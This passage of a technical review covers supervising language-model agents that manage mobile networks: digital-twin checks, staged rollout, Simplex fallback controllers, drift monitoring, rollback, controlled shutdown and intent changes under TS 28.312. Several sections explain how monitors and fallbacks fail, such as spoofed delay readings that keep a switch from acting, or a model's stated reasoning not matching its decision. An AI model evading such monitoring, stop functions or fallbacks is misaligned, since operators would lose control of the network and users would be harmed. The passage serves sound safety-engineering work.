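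Stale data causes a different kind of error, since even a perfect model makes wrong predictions about a network that has changed. *Towards a Robust Transport Network With Self-adaptive Network Digital Twin* tested this with 25,100 traffic flows, of which 536 exceeded their delay limits. The 2025 study found that the digital twin predicted these violations less well when it stopped synchronising with the network. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of such a twin, because one that never predicted a violation would be right about 98% of the time but miss every flow that was late.

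Several designs test whether a prediction is still usable. In *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (2026), each update from the twin carries its time, model version and uncertainty, and each type of action has its own limits on how old and how uncertain an update can be. Aether links each test to a snapshot of the network. If the live network changes in a way that affects the test, the twin repeats only the relevant checks.

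Designers disagree about what to do when no valid prediction is available. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) checks only commands in slower loops, using a simplified twin that takes 85 milliseconds per check. If the twin can't validate a command in time, the system rejects it and uses a safe fallback. *Agentic AI-RAN* instead lets the controller continue with live measurements and more conservative safeguards. Rejection seems better for an optional improvement, such as saving energy. During an outage, though, doing nothing also causes harm, and cautious action may cause less.

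### Safe states and unsafe transitions

A change can pass every test of its final state and still cause an outage while it is being applied. Suppose router A sends traffic to router B, which sends it on to the internet. The operator wants to reverse this, so that B sends traffic to A, which sends it on. Both arrangements work. But if B changes first, B sends traffic to A while A is still sending it to B, and packets circulate between them until A changes too. If A changes first, both routers briefly send traffic straight to the internet, which causes no outage.

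Bilal and colleagues express the requirement as

I(x_t) = 1 for every time t from 0 to T

where x_t is the state of the network at time t, T is the end of the rollout, and I equals 1 when all the required invariants hold. A verifier can check the intermediate states as well as the last one. Two routers that each change once have only two possible intermediate states, but ten routers have 1,022. The operator can avoid checking most of these by fixing the order of the changes, which leaves nine intermediate states. Each router then has to confirm its change before the next one starts.

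That confirmation must come from evidence that the change took effect. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues found that a base station on their test network could report success over E2 without applying the change. If router A did the same, B would change too early and create the loop.

Staged rollout also limits the damage from errors that earlier tests missed. It applies a change to a small part of the network first and then expands in steps. Engineers call the first stage a canary. For example, an operator might change the handover settings in two cells, measure dropped calls for an hour, and then extend the change to 20 cells and later 200. Wu and colleagues recommend a very small first stage for high-risk changes, with automatic rollback if measurements become abnormal. For bulk deletions and changes to core routes, they also require approval from a second, highly privileged account.

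Staging has its own risks. It runs old and new settings side by side, and that mixture may break an invariant that each satisfies alone, so the operator has to verify every stage. A small canary can also miss problems that depend on scale. Two cells that push users to their neighbours may cause no trouble, but if 200 cells do so, there could be no cell left to take those users.

Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, call it an open question which properties an operator can guarantee before deployment and which need evidence from the live network. The methods above suggest a rough division. A verifier can establish isolation in advance if its model of the network is correct, but delay depends on what users do next, so an operator can only estimate it beforehand and then measure it after deployment.

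### Who decides what is acceptable

Belter and Głąbowski object that a twin predicts the effects of a change but doesn't decide whether to allow them. This applies even to a perfect twin. Suppose it correctly predicts that a change will cut delay for 900 users and disconnect 20. The simulation doesn't determine whether the change is worth making, and the answer may depend on whether one of the 20 is an ambulance crew.

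The operator still makes this decision when using OpenTwin, which allows or blocks actions based on a safe region and an acceptable error rate that the operator chose. If the operator's limits cover average delay but not disconnections, the twin will approve the change above.

Some of the judgement can be written into a formula. Bilal and colleagues propose a risk score for a change:

risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

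A change's risk score is a weighted sum of its reach, its novelty and one minus its test coverage. Reach is an estimate of how much of the network the change could affect, novelty is how far it differs from changes known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly the tests check what it alters. The change goes ahead only if its score is below a threshold and it passes the policy and invariant checks. With illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a change with a reach of 0.2, novelty of 0.5 and coverage of 0.9 scores 0.27. If coverage falls to 0.4, the score rises to 0.37, and a threshold of 0.3 would block the change even though its predicted effects are the same.

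The operator still has to choose the weights and threshold, and a person has to decide cases the policies don't settle. Auge and colleagues leave critical deployment decisions and risk acceptance to the operator.

A judgement also depends on the conditions at the time. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and watching for conditions that would invalidate them. If an engineer accepted a change because the neighbouring cell was at 60% load, and the load reaches 75% before the command runs, the system would have to check the decision again. Belter and Głąbowski present an initial architecture and formal model but have not yet tested the approach experimentally.

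## Monitoring, fallback and shutdown

A change can pass every check and still go wrong once it is live. Suppose a model moves a third of the users in Cell 7 to Cell 8. The new settings are within their limits, the operator has authorised the move, and the digital twin predicts a delay of 13 ms. Ten minutes later, a late train stops in Cell 8 and a thousand phones connect. The decision was sound when made, but users now get poor service. The operator must notice this, take control from the model if necessary, and return the network to a working state.

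### What to monitor

Operators need to monitor the network's KPIs, the agent's behaviour and the policy in force, because a problem can appear in any one of them while the other two look normal.

| What to monitor | Typical signs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network KPIs | Delay, dropped calls, load | Harm to users, whatever the cause | Harm that no KPI measures |
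| Agent behaviour | Changes per hour, failed commands, reversed changes | An agent stuck in a loop | A harmful decision that looks routine |
| Policy in force | Version, expiry time, whether the equipment has applied it | An emergency policy that has outlasted the emergency | A current policy with a bad rule in it |

The NGMN Alliance wants anomaly detection to compare each agent's behaviour with expected bounds while the agent works, and to trigger containment and rollback if necessary. *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists useful measures, including how long actions take, how often commands fail, how often someone rolls a change back, and how many tokens the agent uses. Unusual behaviour doesn't prove there is a fault, because a good agent would also make far more changes than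 usual during an outage. A pause is therefore probably a better first response than an automatic rollback.

Agents can also get worse gradually. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, call this agent drift and distinguish four kinds:

| Drift | What gets worse | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
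| Goal | How well the agent achieves its goals | Compare live tasks with the tasks used for evaluation |
| Context | The relevance or accuracy of the information it works from | Monitor what it retrieves |
| Reasoning | Its planning and decisions | Track success rates and choice of tools, or have another model judge its work |
| Collaboration | Its dealings with tools and other agents | Track how often those interactions succeed |

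These methods are retrospective. They can show that an agent's decisions were worse this week than last, but they do not stop a bad decision as it happens.

A simpler problem is that someone may have replaced the software. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, describes a defence that detects tampering by checking a cryptographic fingerprint of a running xApp's code. An operator can't run this check on a language model that an outside provider hosts and may update.

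### The Simplex architecture

Monitoring is only useful if something safe can take over. The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers trust. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes it as the dominant proposal for using learned controllers safely in radio networks. Engineers verify only the simple controller and the switch between the two, both of which are small and deterministic.

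*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety constraint and operating limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can also keep the system safe from then on. An aircraft diving steeply just above the ground is in an admissible state because it hasn't crashed yet, but the state isn't recoverable because no manoeuvre can save it. The system therefore has to switch to the simple controller while its state is still recoverable.

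With a language model as the advanced controller and a standard handover rule with fixed settings as the fallback, each cycle would go like this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as moving users to Cell 8.
2. The switch, or decision module, works out whether the network would still be recoverable after the action.
3. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the handover rule takes control.
4. The handover rule keeps control until the network has settled, and then the model can resume.

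A policy gate blocks individual actions but leaves the model in control. Simplex replaces the model with a backup controller, which is better when the model keeps proposing bad actions or when doing nothing would also cause harm.

The fourth step needs a waiting time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control only after the system has had time to stabilise under the simple controller. Without this delay, control could switch back and forth between the two controllers near the threshold. The delay doesn't stop the model from repeating its mistake, so an operator could also require an engineer's approval before returning control after, say, the third switch in an hour.

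### When the fallback must take over

A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the system can change and how often the switch checks it. Suppose delay must stay under 100 ms and can rise by at most 20 ms per second. The switch makes a decision every 2 seconds, and the handover to the fallback takes another half a second. If L is the limit, r the fastest rise, T the decision period and s the switching time, then:

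switching point = L − r × (T + s) = 100 − 20 × (2 + 0.5) = 50 ms

Suppose the switch reads a delay of 49 ms and leaves the model in control. Two seconds later, the delay is 89 ms and the switch acts. The fallback takes control half a second after that, when the delay is 99 ms. If the switching point were 60 ms, the switch would leave the model in control at a reading of 59 ms, and the delay would reach 109 ms before the fallback took control.

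The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Calculation | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 − 20 × 2.5 | 50 ms |
| The switch checks every 0.1 seconds | 100 − 20 × 0.6 | 88 ms |
| The fallback needs one more second to stop the rise | 100 − 20 × 3.5 | 30 ms |
| Delay can rise by 40 ms per second | 100 − 40 × 2.5 | 0 ms |

If delay is normally around 55 ms, the model would almost never be in control with a switching point of 50 ms. Checking more often solves this and takes little compute. The switch only compares a number with a threshold, so it can run many times between the model's decisions.

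The last row is more serious, because no threshold works if conditions can deteriorate that fast. The 20 ms figure also has to hold for every action the model is allowed to take. If the model can put a busy cell to sleep, delay could jump at once, and a threshold on current delay would react too late. The switch would have to evaluate the proposed action before it is carried out, or the operator would have to forbid that action.

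### What Simplex can't guarantee in a network

Aircraft have a more dependable fallback than networks do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a collision-avoidance system whose safety controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up, a maneuver whose effect engineers know. A handover rule can't control how many people try to connect. If enough people arrive at a station, no setting will keep delay under 100 ms for all of them, and the fallback would have to refuse some connections. Any guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how much traffic can arrive and how fast.

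Engineers also have to work out which states are recoverable. They can calculate approximate conditions in advance or verify each case while the system runs. Some of the run-time methods in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) use a stored safe profile if verification takes too long. With either approach, an error in estimating which states are recoverable moves the switching point.

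The switch also needs correct measurements. If a fault or an attacker holds the reported delay at 40 ms, the switch will never act, whatever delay users actually experience. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the switch and the safety controller both run in every control cycle. An operator that puts them on the same server as the model could lose all three in one crash.

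Some designs use a weaker fallback. If the language model in *Agentic AI-RAN* doesn't respond in time, the faster controller keeps running the last validated plan and the slower one retrieves the most recent approved policy. This handles a short interruption well. But if conditions have changed since the plan was approved, the plan may be causing the problem.

Belter and Głąbowski point out that Simplex usually protects one vehicle or machine, whereas a network has many controllers that act on timescales from milliseconds to hours. One controller's fallback can invalidate another's assumptions, so they propose tracking the dependencies between decisions.

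### Predicting failures across several intents

A KPI threshold may give little warning of a failure, and when several services share equipment, it may also point to the wrong service. Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *Untangling Co-Drift*, try to predict failures and identify their source. They give each intent a region of acceptable KPI values. An intent drifts when its KPIs keep moving towards the edge of that region, and it fails when they leave the region.

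The MILD system monitors three services that the control loop depends on: telemetry, which collects measurements; analytics, which interprets them; and an API, which passes decisions to the network. A processor shortage in analytics can make the telemetry queue grow and the API slow down. All three services then look faulty, although only analytics needs repair.

Every minute, MILD reads eight KPIs, including processor use, queue length and API delay, along with their averages and variability over the last 5 and 15 minutes. One part of a neural network estimates the probability that each intent will fail within a set period, and another estimates how likely each service is to be the root cause. MILD raises an alert when the smoothed probability of failure passes a threshold.

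Hossain and Aljoby tested MILD on 200,000 minutes of synthetic data and on two laboratory testbeds. One testbed ran the three services in software containers, and the other connected them through an emulated network with injected delay and packet loss. The comparison rows give the best result from five simpler methods.

| Measure | Synthetic data | Service testbed | Network testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
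| Prediction period | 120 min | 50 min | 15 min |
| Failures detected | 98.9% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| Failures detected, best other method | 99.4% | 86.9% | 55.5% |
| Root cause correct | 89.7% | 66.8% | 89.0% |
| Root cause correct, best other method | 81.0% | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| Average warning | 100 min | 32 min | 8.6 min |
| False alarms per day | 5.0 | 8.2 | 8.3 |

On the synthetic data, simpler methods detected failures as well as MILD did, and MILD's main advantage was in finding the cause. On the network testbed, MILD was far better at both detecting failures and finding their cause. A warning of 8.6 minutes is plenty for an automatic fallback but short for an engineer who first has to understand the problem. On the service testbed, automatic repairs based on MILD's diagnosis would have missed the real cause about a third of the time.

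One team could cope with eight false alarms a day, but these come from only three intents. At the same rate per intent, a network with 1,000 intents would produce more than 2,700 a day. An operator could let an alert trigger closer monitoring automatically, but should require more evidence before rolling anything back.

MILD also learns from past failures that experts have labelled with their causes. Without the training step that uses those causes, root-cause accuracy on the service testbed fell to 21% and false alarms more than doubled. Serious failures are rare in a well-run network, so an operator may have few examples to label. The tests included no data from a live network.

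Hossain and Aljoby also suggest running models with different prediction periods to estimate how urgent a failure is. In their example, models with periods of 120, 60 and 20 minutes first raised alerts 128, 97 and 42 minutes before the failure. The alerts came in the right order, but an engineer who expected the failure within 20 minutes of the last model's first alert would actually have had about twice that long.

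### Counting violations in traffic

KPIs measure how well the network performs, but not whether the operator permits its traffic. Haikal, Ismail and Hammad (2026), in *Bridging High-Level Intent and Network Execution*, checked traffic against policy using 100.9 million flows from a honeynet, a network of decoy systems that attracts attackers. They counted a flow as a violation if the policy didn't allow its destination port, the number that identifies a service. They counted it as intent drift if its combination of source, destination, port and protocol was not among the 100 most common in the data.

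| Policy | Services allowed | Violations | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Web | 95.0 million (94%) | 89.0 million (88%) |
| Balanced | Web, secure remote login, exchange of routes | 93.0 million (92%) | 89.0 million (88%) |
| Permissive | All of these, plus file transfer and Telnet | 87.7 million (87%) | 89.0 million (88%) |

A looser policy reduces violations but could not have changed the drift figure, because drift is defined without reference to the policy. Haikal and colleagues call this result a compliance paradox. The definition also leaves out the operator's intent, so a new customer's ordinary traffic would count as drift, while an attack common enough to be in the top 100 would not. The researchers report no detection accuracy, and their percentages would be very different on a working network, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy.

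Identical traffic produced 7.3 million fewer violations under the permissive policy than under the strict one. An operator that looks only at the count could therefore mistake a looser policy for a safer network. Operators can avoid this by recording the policy version with every count or by recalculating violations for old traffic under the new policy.

### Rollback and its limits

Once monitoring has found a harmful change, the operator may want to reverse it. Ma and colleagues describe three scopes for rollback:

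- **Step:** undo one action and keep the rest. If a script fails while an agent is setting up a new device, the operator undoes the script but keeps the software the agent has already downloaded.
- **Task:** undo everything since the task began, such as a failed attempt to set up a service across several devices.
- **Context:** undo several related tasks, for example when an agent has made three rounds of repairs based on the same wrong diagnosis.

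A wider scope is more likely to remove the fault, but it also removes more good changes. If the first of the three repairs fixed a separate problem, undoing the whole context brings that problem back.

Restoring an old value can also overwrite someone else's work, such as an engineer's adjustment to a handover bias after the agent changed it. As with the policy gate, the remedy is to check the current value first.

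Sometimes a configuration change blocks its own rollback. If a new access rule cuts the connection between the management system and a router, the command to remove the rule can't reach the router. Engineers can guard against this with a confirmed commit, in which the router restores its old configuration unless it receives a confirmation within a set time.

A rollback can restore a cell's settings, but it can't undo effects on users, such as a dropped emergency call. Nor can it recover deleted data unless someone kept a copy. The NGMN Alliance asks for risky actions to be reversible "where necessary", but some necessary actions can't be reversed. For those, the operator has to rely on earlier safeguards, such as simulation, a small initial rollout or a person's approval. It also makes sense to test the rollback before making the change, since a stored configuration may no longer work with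 newer software.

### Stopping an agent

Killing a dangerous agent's process can make matters worse. In the earlier example of two routers, stopping the agent after router B had changed but before router A had would leave traffic circulating between them. The NGMN Alliance therefore requires a stopped agent to go through a controlled shutdown that protects the live network and saves all operational data, including logs. A person can trigger the shutdown, or it can start automatically when a KPI, the agent's behaviour or a security breach crosses a red line.

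The NGMN Alliance doesn't specify the sequence. A reasonable one would be:

1. The gate stops accepting new actions from the agent.
2. The fallback controller takes over.
3. Separate software completes or reverses any unfinished change.
4. The system saves the agent's logs, plans and current state, then ends its process.

In this order, a slow shutdown does not delay the fallback. The third step needs software with its own permission to change the network, because the agent has just lost its access. The operator also has to deal with policies the agent has already issued. In A1GENT, for example, the xApps keep following the last policy when the language model stops responding, so stopping the model alone would leave a bad policy in force.

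Ma and colleagues also require a temporary pause that preserves the agent's state while an engineer investigates. Both the pause and the hard stop must work independently of the model's reasoning, because an agent in an endless loop may never process a stop message. Before resuming, the agent needs fresh measurements, or it will continue with a plan for a network that has since changed.

### Do static guardrails assume too much?

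The July 2026 documents by Wu, Ma and their colleagues are individual Internet-Drafts written by engineers at Huawei, Cisco, Telefónica and, for the problem statement, China Mobile. Their main argument is that static guardrails, such as input checks, lists of permitted operations and approvals before an action, work only if someone can list every failure in advance. Language-model agents may do things nobody anticipated, so operators also need to observe agents and intervene while they run.

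Static guardrails that list what is forbidden can miss actions that nobody predicted, but those that list what is permitted are much less likely to. The policy gate in NetInjectBench blocks any configuration change without a matching approval, including changes that nobody has thought of. A range limit likewise blocks an extreme value whatever the model's reason for choosing it. The drafts group both types together and so understate what static guardrails can do.

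The case for monitoring, fallback and shutdown is stronger when permitted actions cause harm. Wu and colleagues note that guardrails usually evaluate one input or output at a time, so a series of valid steps can add up to a bad result. A limit on total changes or a joint constraint catches some of these cases, but only if the operator knows which totals matter. Guardrails also can't detect when a change in conditions, such as a train arriving, has made a good decision bad.

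Run-time monitoring also requires choices in advance, such as whether 100 ms is too much delay or how unusual an agent's behaviour must be to raise an alarm. The advantage is that the operator only has to list the harms that matter, not everything that could cause them. A delay threshold works equally well whether the cause is a crowd, a broken cable or a strange decision by the model.

### What the drafts would add

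Many of Ma and colleagues' requirements resemble the safeguards in earlier sections, such as maintenance windows, fresh data and narrow permissions. The most useful addition would be a common way to intervene. How an operator pauses or stops an agent currently depends on the software framework its developers used, and Wu and colleagues describe most interventions as all or nothing. An operator with agents from five suppliers might need five procedures in an emergency. With a shared interface, one supervisor could pause any agent, reduce its access to read-only, or correct a planned change before it runs.

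Ma and colleagues also want a record that connects each network change to the evidence and reasoning behind it. This would help an engineer find out whether an agent misread the intent, relied on old data or chose the wrong tool. However, a model's written explanation may not match what led to its decision, so the recorded inputs and commands are more reliable evidence than the reasoning.

Escalation has a similar weakness. In the proposed design, an agent passes a decision to a person when the situation is ambiguous, policies conflict or its confidence is below a threshold. An agent that is confident but wrong would not escalate the decision. If the operator raises the threshold to catch more mistakes, engineers get more requests, and Wu and colleagues consider constant reliance on people impractical given the speed and volume of agents' work.

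These requirements do not yet have a protocol, a data format or test results. Ma and colleagues say that a supervisor must be able to stop an agent "immediately", but give no time limit. An operator couldn't set a safe threshold from that requirement alone, because in the delay example, each extra second needed to switch would lower the switching point by 20 ms.

The draft also states that its requirements introduce no new security vulnerabilities. That seems too optimistic, since an intruder who took control of a shared stop function could shut down every agent in the network at once. The stop function would need protection at least as strong as the approval system's, and the fallback controllers would have to be able to run the whole network without the agents.

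## Changing the intent while the network is running

Operators change a network's goals more often than its limits. A district might need fast downloads in the afternoon and dependable voice calls an hour later, while the rule against overloading neighbouring cells applies all day. The network has to switch goals while it carries traffic and keep every limit in place. In A1GENT, a new intent can change the tunable values but not the hard limits around them.

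### From request to report

ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026) gives the fullest procedure for changing an intent. It is the published form of TS 28.312, a specification from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies for mobile networks. One party states the intent and another fulfils it. 3GPP calls them the consumer and the producer, while TM Forum's *TMF921 Intent Management API User Guide v5.0.0* (2024) calls them the owner and the handler. ETSI's *ZSM PoC 13 Final Report*, on a trial of intents for network slices, treats the two pairs of terms as equivalent. The owner can be a person or another system.

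Each target in an intent has a name, a condition and a value, such as "download speed, greater than, 12 Mbit/s". Suppose the owner raises the value to 15. Under TS 28.312, the change goes like this:

1. The handler receives the request, overwrites the old value and confirms the change.
2. It checks whether the network can meet the new target, using recent measurements, past experience, a simulation or fixed rules.
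3. If the answer is no, it tells the owner why and may recommend a change. The owner can then revise, suspend or delete the intent.
4. If the answer is yes, the handler decides which equipment to change and how. A model could make this decision.
5. It applies the new settings.
6. It keeps measuring and adjusting, and reports whether the network meets the target.

At any moment the intent is in one of seven states:

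| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The handler has recorded a new or changed intent |
| Compliant | The check found that the network can meet it |
| Fulfilled | The handler considers that the network meets it |
| Degraded | The network used to meet it but no longer does |
| Suspended | The owner or the handler has put it on hold |
| Fulfilment failed | The check found it infeasible, or the handler can do nothing more to meet it |
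| Terminated | The owner has deleted it |

A change sends an intent back to "acknowledged" from any state except "terminated".

The order of the first two steps is risky because the handler overwrites the old target before it checks the new one, and no step restores the old target if the check fails. The base stations may keep their old settings, but the handler no longer has a workable target, so the owner has to send the 12 Mbit/s target again. An operator can also configure the handler to skip the check, always or in certain cases.

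An owner can avoid this by first submitting the new target as a separate intent that only checks feasibility and changes nothing in the network. If the target is feasible, the owner changes the intent's purpose to fulfilment. That change doesn't trigger another check, so a link that could carry 15 Mbit/s during the first check may no longer be able to when the handler acts. In ETSI's slice trial, the radio domain reserves resources as soon as it finds an intent feasible. This keeps other services from taking the capacity, but the radio signal can still get worse.

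### Permitted and satisfying actions

Let x be the current state of the network and I the intent. P(x) is the set of actions that the operator's policy permits in that state, and S(I, x) is the set of actions that would satisfy the intent. The model may choose an action a only if it is in both sets:

a ∈ P(x) ∩ S(I, x)

When the operator replaces I with a new intent I′, the condition becomes:

a ∈ P(x) ∩ S(I′, x)

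Only the second set has changed, so an owner can't use an intent to get an action the policy forbids, however urgent the request.

Suppose a radio link carries voice calls and downloads, and the model decides how much capacity the downloads get. The policy permits between 2 and 20 Mbit/s and always reserves 1 Mbit/s for voice. In *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents*, Triolo, Valcarenghi and Paolini (2026) tested a traffic controller at the two link capacities shown in the table. The other figures are illustrative, and all are in Mbit/s.

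| Link capacity | Minimum for downloads | Permitted | Satisfying | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 2 to 20 | 12 to 24 | 12 to 20 |
| 24 | 15 | 2 to 20 | 15 to 24 | 15 to 20 |
| 24 | 22 | 2 to 20 | 22 to 24 | None |
| 11.5 | 15 | 2 to 10.5 | None | None |

Raising the minimum from 12 to 15 leaves the model fewer choices but does not change what it is permitted to do. A minimum of 22 is within the link's capacity, but the policy forbids it. On the weaker link, the policy is the same, but the permitted range shrinks because the voice reserve leaves only 10.5 Mbit/s for everything else.

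Ordinary software can often use the rules and the current state to check whether an action is in P(x), but the model can only predict whether the action is in S(I, x).

Abdelrazek, Ertas and Silva (2026), in *A Standardized Ontology for Intent-Based Security Management in Autonomous Networks*, work through a similar choice on paper. Someone is attacking a 5G base station, and the intent requires a response within 50 ms that adds no more than 20 ms to network delay. The system has two candidates:

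| Response | Time to stop the attack | Added delay | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of traffic | 10 ms | 35 ms | No |
| Throttling requests | 30 ms | 15 ms | Yes |

The selection rule picks the fastest response that meets every limit, which here is throttling. If the operator lowered the limit on added delay to 10 ms, neither response would qualify, so the rule would select nothing.

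Both limits are part of the intent, so a new intent could also raise the ceiling to 40 ms and allow packet inspection, unless a policy sets the same limit. The system also relies on the delay listed in each tool's description, so it will still select throttling even if throttling really adds 25 ms.

### When no action qualifies

No model can solve the case in the last row of the first table, because a link whose capacity has fallen from 24 to 11.5 Mbit/s can't carry 15 Mbit/s of downloads. A better model might recognise this sooner or find a better compromise. *Towards zero-touch autonomy*, by Njah, Jaafar and colleagues, classes this as a conflict between a policy and the state of the network rather than between two policies.

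Pursuing a target that the network cannot meet can make service worse. If the model gave downloads the whole link, they would get 11.5 Mbit/s instead of 10.5, which is still 3.5 short of the target, and voice calls would stop. The reserve in the policy prevents this. Each new setting the controller tries also disturbs traffic, so it should stop once it has established that the target is out of reach.

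The right response depends on why no action has turned up:

| Obstacle | Example | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The network lacks capacity | 15 Mbit/s on a link of 11.5 | The owner, by lowering the target, or engineers, by adding capacity |
| The policy forbids every action that would work | 22 Mbit/s with a ceiling of 20 | Whoever is responsible for the policy |
| An action exists but the model has not found it | The model allots 12 Mbit/s when 16 would meet the target | A conventional optimiser, another model or an engineer |

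The handler should tell the owner which of these applies. TS 28.312 has only two codes for why an intent is infeasible: the owner expressed it incorrectly, or it conflicts with another intent. The handler can also identify the target that failed, but neither code means that a link is too weak or that a policy forbids the change. An automated owner couldn't tell from the code whether to wait, lower the target or ask for a different policy.

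The network also needs a target in the meantime. Keeping the previous intent works if the only problem is that the new request was too high. For example, an owner who asks for 22 Mbit/s on a healthy link can go back to 15 Mbit/s. This doesn't help on the weakened link, which can't deliver even the original 12 Mbit/s.

The owner and handler can negotiate a target that is within reach. Under TS 28.312, the owner can leave a value blank and ask the handler for the best it could achieve, without any change to the network. In this example the answer would be 10.5 Mbit/s. They can also negotiate while the handler is fulfilling the intent. The handler then lists possible outcomes and their side effects, and the owner picks one. ETSI gives the example of an owner who asks for a 20% cut in energy use, which the handler could achieve by reducing coverage or serving fewer users.

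Owners can't count on a handler to negotiate. Under TS 28.312, a handler fulfils an intent without negotiation by default. TM Forum set out the requirements for its interface in *TMF921A Intent Management API Profile v1.1.0* (2022), and version 5.0.0, still a beta, covers negotiation. But Ericsson's *Intent in Modeling and Interface* (2022), a set of slides for a TM Forum meeting, requires only setting, removing and reporting on an intent. Asking for an estimate and judging proposed solutions are optional. 3GPP has also not settled exactly what counts as an outcome or how a handler should report side effects. It may do so in Release 20, for which it has begun to prepare files such as *Scenario specific Intent Expectations* (2026).

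When there is no time to negotiate, the handler can use preferences that the owner stated earlier. One example in TS 28.312 combines a limit on end-to-end delay, a stricter preference about delay over the radio link, and a minimum speed of 50 Mbit/s. If the handler can't meet the radio preference, it can drop it and keep the other two. The owner can also supply a utility function that weights each measurement by its importance. The function ranks outcomes but doesn't forbid any, so absolute limits still belong in the policy because even the best available outcome could be unacceptable.

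An owner who expects the problem can write the exception into the intent. 3GPP allows targets that apply only under stated conditions, as in "keep handover failures below 2% if load is above 80%". The download target could require 15 Mbit/s when the link can carry at least 16 Mbit/s, and 8 Mbit/s otherwise. If none of these remedies applies, the handler has to escalate and run the fallback controller or the last safe settings until someone decides.

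3GPP's *Intent Life Cycle Management* points out that capacity can also change after the handler has accepted an intent. If the network was delivering 15 Mbit/s when the link weakened, the intent becomes "degraded" and can return to "fulfilled" once the link recovers. If the owner instead first asks for 15 Mbit/s while the link is weak, the intent goes to "fulfilment failed". The handler then won't resume by itself when capacity returns to 24 Mbit/s, because the owner must modify the intent before it can be fulfilled.

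### The traffic-control xApp

Triolo and colleagues tested a language model that responds to changes in intent. Their xApp builds on TC-RAN, a system that lets xApps control how a base station queues and forwards packets. Normally, a designer fixes the arrangement of components, called the pipeline, in advance. If a new intent needs a different pipeline, someone has to stop the xApp, work out which pipeline would suit and redeploy the xApp. In the new design, the model selects a pipeline while the network runs.

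The xApp calls the model at regular intervals and whenever the intent changes. The prompt contains the intent, the latest measurements from E2 and the current pipeline. The model replies in JSON, a structured text format. It can either keep the current pipeline or propose an ordered list of components with their settings. It has five components to choose from:

| Component | What it does | In the static baseline | In the default configuration |
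|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Sorts packets into separate queues | Yes | Yes |
| CoDel queue | Drops packets when they keep waiting longer than a target time | Yes | Yes |
| Pacer | Passes on only as much data as the radio link can take | Yes | No |
| Scheduler | Decides the order in which queues are served | No | No |
| Shaper | Caps the speed of one queue | No | No |

Ordinary software then checks the reply's format against a schema, discards any component not on the list, and clips numbers to fixed ranges. For example, the CoDel queue's target time must be between 5 and 100 ms, so 400 ms becomes 100 ms. If the pipeline is invalid, the software installs the default configuration.

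Discarding one component can leave a pipeline that the model never proposed, so it might be safer to reject the whole reply. But the default configuration has no shaper, so falling back to it after one invalid reply could remove a cap on downloads that voice traffic depends on. Keeping the last valid pipeline would avoid this, but the model may have chosen that pipeline for a different intent. Invalid replies were rare in the tests, where 98.6% to 100% of replies passed, depending on the model.

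The test network consisted of a software base station and one device, connected by a simulated radio link. A steady 1 Mbit/s UDP stream represented a voice or gaming service, which degrades when packets are late or lost. UDP does not resend lost packets. Six downloads competed with the stream and filled the link, using TCP, which adjusts its speed to congestion. Over 160 seconds, the intent changed from throughput to reliability and back. The model was Qwen3-8B. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times. The static baseline installed its pipeline when packets first waited more than 10 ms in the radio buffer, and then never changed it.

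The researchers divided each run into five-second windows. In each window they measured the 95th percentile of UDP delay, the share of UDP packets lost and the total TCP speed. A window scores 1 if it meets every condition of the current intent and 0 otherwise. For window k, the intent satisfaction ratio is the average score over N runs:

ISR(k) = (S₁(k) + S₂(k) + … + S_N(k)) ÷ N

If eight of the ten runs meet every condition between 40 and 45 seconds, the ratio for that window is 0.8. A run that meets only two of the three conditions counts as a failure. The ratio doesn't show how serious a failure is, since losing slightly too many packets counts the same as losing all of them.

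| Test | Language model | Static baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changing intent, whole run | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Changing intent, reliability phase | Mostly 0.8 to 1.0 | About 0.2 |
| Fixed intent, weakened link | About 0.88 | About 0.35 to 0.45 |

On average, the xApp failed to meet its intent for about 14 of the 160 seconds, compared with 77 for the baseline. This gap depends on when the intent changes. The xApp's ratio dipped at 30 and 120 seconds, just after it changed the pipeline. If the intent changed at roughly those times, the reliability phase lasted about 90 seconds. A baseline that scored 0.2 in that phase and 0.93 in the others would average 0.52. With a reliability phase of only 30 seconds, the same baseline would average 0.79.

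The dips show that even a good change can cause temporary violations. Installing a pipeline took only 1.22 ms, but packets already in the queues had to drain, and TCP needed several round trips to settle at its new speed. A monitor that rolls back any change after the first violation would undo good changes. The operator could allow a grace period of a few seconds for the intent's targets, but the hard limits should apply throughout.

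The model took 1.47 seconds on average to decide, which is longer than the near-real-time RIC allows for a whole control loop. The xApp can still work with this delay because the base station keeps forwarding packets while the model runs. Meanwhile, though, the network still has a pipeline meant for the previous intent.

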